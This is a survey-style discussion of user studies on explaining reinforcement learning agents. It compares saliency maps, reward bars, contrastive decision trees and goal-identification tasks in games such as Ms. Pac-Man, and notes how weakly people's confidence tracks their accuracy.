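*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) measured analysts' opinions and performance when they used several kinds of Shapley explanation. The explanations were for a prediction model, not a reinforcement learning agent. No kind reliably made the analysts' decisions more accurate or saved time on the most complex cases, but three kinds made the analysts considerably more confident than no explanation did. The study warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without enough checking.

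People's ratings are also not very consistent. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured trust in two systems with a single question after each scenario and a longer questionnaire at the end. Of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, 27 gave scores that differed by at least 2 points out of 10 between the two measures. He excluded them from the analysis, which made the remaining data cleaner, but their scores show how unreliable a single trust question can be.

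Ratings and performance can also improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant used both a new kind of explanation and an older one. For some questions, they saw a map where a task had failed and an explanation of which conditions were not met, then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered more questions correctly with the new explanations and rated them higher. The prediction questions make this good evidence of understanding, since the ratings might have risen without it.

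### Maps and bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the study that found the "paranoid" agent, compared saliency maps with reward bars. None of its 124 participants, all from Oregon State University, had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four map quadrants each turn. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both.

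The bars showed six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort. For each bar, the maps showed how the estimate changed when the software altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or reducing its health by 30%. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation assigned to their group. They therefore had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation to predict correctly.

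At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts. Four basic concepts were worth 25% each, and the researchers added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for errors.

The researchers reported that only the group that saw both maps and bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). Both of these comparisons include the group that saw maps and bars together, so they can't show how much either would help by itself.

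The descriptions also show what people took from each explanation. Of the 46 people who said that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. This may not reflect much insight, because the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Noticing the agent's paranoia is better evidence of insight, since nobody had told participants about it and all eight people who noticed it had seen the bars. However, only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars noticed it.

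The researchers also credit saliency maps with helping people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps. About half of all participants had seen them, so 10 or more of the 15 would have done so by chance about 15% of the time.

The prediction results are less encouraging, as no group improved over the 14 decisions and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the group with no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations could help little. At two others, every group did worse than guessing because the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At one of these, the agent's attention to its own health was crucial, and everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The bars showed the agent's expected gains and losses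 but not that these estimates depended on its health.

At three decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both considered several factors and chose wrongly.

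Seeing both explanations also added more processing time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, adds that the combination imposed a disproportionately high mental load. The group that described the agent best was not the best at predicting it, which a study using only one of these measures would have missed.

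### Naming an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues also tested reward bars, but they asked participants to say, for each pair of reward types, which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. They ran one study with 127 people and a simulated highway, and another with 159 people and Pac-Man. Each study used agents with different priorities. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane.

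Everyone saw a small selection of the agent's states. For half of the participants, the software chose states at random from recorded play, so common situations were more likely to appear. For the other half it used HIGHLIGHTS, a method that looks for states where the choice of action matters a lot. On the highway, it measured this by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

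In Pac-Man it used the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the game has redundant actions that always have low Q-values. Half of each group saw short videos of the selected states, and the other half saw still images with reward bars.

The bars led to significantly more correct answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars. On average, HIGHLIGHTS with bars was no better than randomly chosen states with bars. It seemed more useful when two priorities were close together:

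| Comparison | Random states | HIGHLIGHTS | Random states and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: speeding up or changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man: blue ghosts or normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. None of the Pac-Man groups did that well on this comparison, and adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS made almost no difference. The agent's Q-values for ghosts and normal pills were close, so the bars did not make the answer obvious.

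Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have been "too suited" to their task. The problem seems more serious in Pac-Man, where there are far more pills than ghosts, so a reward's size doesn't determine how much it influences the agent. The researchers decided which answers were correct by watching each agent play and looking at its Q-values, and participants with reward bars saw Q-values from the same source. One of them explained that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Reading the graph is a good way to answer the question, but it doesn't require any further understanding of the agent.

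Satisfaction and confidence hardly reflected the improvement. In the highway environment, they did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, the three groups with HIGHLIGHTS, bars or both gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for the group with random states alone. The groups with bars gave about the same ratings as the group with only HIGHLIGHTS videos, although they answered far more accurately.

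### Is a contrast easier to use than a full description?

An explanation can also describe a whole policy by how it differs from one the reader already knows. This should save the reader from reading about what the two policies share. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether it does.

Participants first memorised how a player, Alice, moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half and down in the upper half, and doesn't move if something blocks her way. Participants then used a decision tree to predict the moves of another player, Bob. Every branch of a *complete* tree ended in one of Bob's actions. Some branches of a *contrastive* tree ended in "same as Alice", so participants had to work out what Alice would do.

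A small tree had 4 or 5 end points and a large one had 9 or 10. Each of the 51 participants used both kinds of tree in all four size combinations.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Seemed easier | Correct with complete, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84%, 92% |
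| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90%, 80% |

People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the contrastive and complete trees, even when the contrastive tree was only about half the size. Its smaller size seems to have only offset the extra work of remembering Alice's rule.

This is a fair warning against assuming that contrasts are always easier, but it doesn't show that they are a bad answer to a "why" question. Alice's policy was an arbitrary rule that participants had just learned, whereas someone who asks "why left rather than right?" already has the foil in mind. The task also required people to read off an action, not to understand a reason. And the researchers used only trees that fit comfortably on a screen. They suspect that contrasts would do better against much larger descriptions. (They also excluded 36 of their original 87 participants for failing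 the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.)

Winikoff's study suggests that contrastive explanations can be much shorter than full ones. His agents follow explicit goals and rules instead of learning from rewards. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. Explaining why it took its own card instead of a colleague's requires only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and rules, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

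He then asked people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each of the 104 people in the analysis received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, with median scores of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 for the two systems, compared with 3.0 and 3.17. But the people who got no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either group's. In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people with none.

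People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one may have used the wrong foil. It gave the reason the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People would have needed that fact if they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

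He assumes that both systems deserve trust, so he counts more trust as an improvement, but the same rise in trust would be harmful if the robot were faulty. He also did not measure whether people could predict what either system would do.

### Which goal is the agent pursuing?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave people a task with a known answer. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

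- *Eat dots:* 1 point for every dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts:* 1 point for every energy pill and every blue ghost.
- *Survive:* half a point for every step without losing a life.
- *Lose a life:* minus half a point for every step alive, so that the best strategy is to die quickly.

Participants saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to choose the agent's goal from these four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

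The study compared four kinds of explanation. The first was a video clip of the agent in a similar situation during its training. The second was a chart and short text about the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, based on the method that splits a Q-value by time. The third was a sentence stating the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, in random order, which gave 400 answers per kind.

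| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating of understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

About five of the 100 people would have got at least three right by guessing, the same number as with the SARFA maps. People did better than guessing on every goal only with the clips.

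People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation were a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the clip, but they were right only about half as often with the sentence. The expected rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in the ratings.

After each answer, participants said how confident they were. The table combines the two lowest confidence levels, and likewise the two highest, with the number of answers in brackets.

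| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Expected rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Next action in words | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| SARFA map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the clips. With the SARFA maps, people were confident in nearly half of their answers and wrong in about three quarters of those. With the next-action sentence, they were confident in more than half of their answers, but these were no more accurate than the rest. Towers and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they say that accuracy with this explanation fell as confidence rose, because accuracy was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels, and the highest figure, 56%, comes from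 only nine answers.

### A minus sign and a familiar strategy

The expected-reward charts did well mostly because of a single goal. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a person could recognise it from the minus sign without understanding anything else on the chart. This clue depends on how the designers wrote the rewards, since an agent that isn't trying to fail can also have negative ones. The cleaning robot, for example, loses a point for every move.

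With the next-action sentence, people did best on the survival agent, identifying it correctly 46.5% of the time. But across all agents, they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers (36%). Someone who chose it at that rate regardless of the explanation would still be right about the survival agent 36% of the time. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from a general expectation about how to play. Towers and colleagues likewise suspect that people were reluctant to believe an agent would try to die.

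The SARFA maps produced the clearest misreadings. For all four agents, the most common answer was wrong:

| Agent's goal | Most common answer with a SARFA map |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues explain that a map works only if the viewer and the network treat the same features as important for the same goal. People seem to have asked which goal would make *them* look at the highlighted objects. But a ghost can matter to an agent that hunts ghosts, one that avoids them and one that tries to get caught, and the map can't show which of these goals the agent has.

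Even the clips caused systematic mistakes when strategies overlapped. For the agent that ate dots, 46 answers named energy pills and ghosts, while only 41 named dots. The mistake is understandable because an agent that collects dots will often eat an energy pill on the way.

### How far do these results reach?

The study used one game and four goals, and a different set of goals could change the ranking. For example, leaving out the agent that tries to lose a life would remove the easiest question for people using the expected-reward charts. Each person answered only four questions per explanation. Some said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after its opening questions. The agents also made moves that didn't suit their goals, which would make any goal harder to recognise.

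A stronger objection is that two of the methods were not designed for this task. SARFA and the next-action sentence each explain a single decision, and they reveal little about the agent's goal because many goals can lead to the same move. The next-action sentence is close to the "no explanation" baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest, since it states what the agent will do but gives no reason. SARFA did no better than this baseline, which shows that people can't infer a goal from its maps and often don't realise this, but doesn't show that the maps misrepresent the network.

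The task also favours the clips. They show several seconds of behaviour, and a goal is easier to recognise from behaviour over time than from a single decision. An ordinary recording of the agent playing might have worked as well, but the study didn't include one. The clips may therefore tell people what an agent is trying to do without telling them anything about how it chooses an action. (Towers and colleagues also developed the two methods that came first and second.)

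They write that their results agree with two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, in which people performed poorly despite high confidence. The agreement is only partial, because in both of those studies some explanations clearly improved performance, but the ratings did not reflect the improvement.

### What each task rewards

SARFA did very well in the chess puzzle study and no better than chance here. These results are consistent because a map can help people find the next move without helping them much to identify the agent's goal. Results for an explanation method are therefore specific to the question people used it to answer.

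Reward bars have the same advantage when the question is about priorities, because the bars display them. A participant can compare two bars and name the right priority without learning whether the agent will act on it. For example, the HRA agent that stood still between a treasure and a pile of gold valued treasure more than gold. A participant could read this correctly from its bars and still wrongly expect it to go and get the treasure. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA too, so a high score on their questions doesn't show that people could have predicted what the agents would do.

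People can also predict an agent's move correctly without seeing which rewards it expects. At some decisions, most of the strategy-game participants who were given no explanation did so.

Rachum and colleagues propose a test that depends less on the form of the explanation: whether it helps someone repair a broken agent. They plan to introduce faults such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes an agent settle for small treasures nearby, or a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high. A language model that can write code then gets one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows, and tries to fix the agent. The score is the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

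score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

If a healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is 0.75. The researchers subtract the score that the same language model achieves without an explanation. If the agent earns 70 points after the model repairs it using the code alone, that score is 0.5, and the explanation is credited with the remaining 0.25.

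Rachum and colleagues have so far published only the benchmark's design and a prediction that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. An explanation could do this by pointing to something true about the agent that isn't the cause of its failure. The benchmark would detect this even if every reader found the explanation convincing. But it would measure what helps a language model rather than a person, and only for faults the researchers invented. They also note that a method could raise the repair score without improving understanding.
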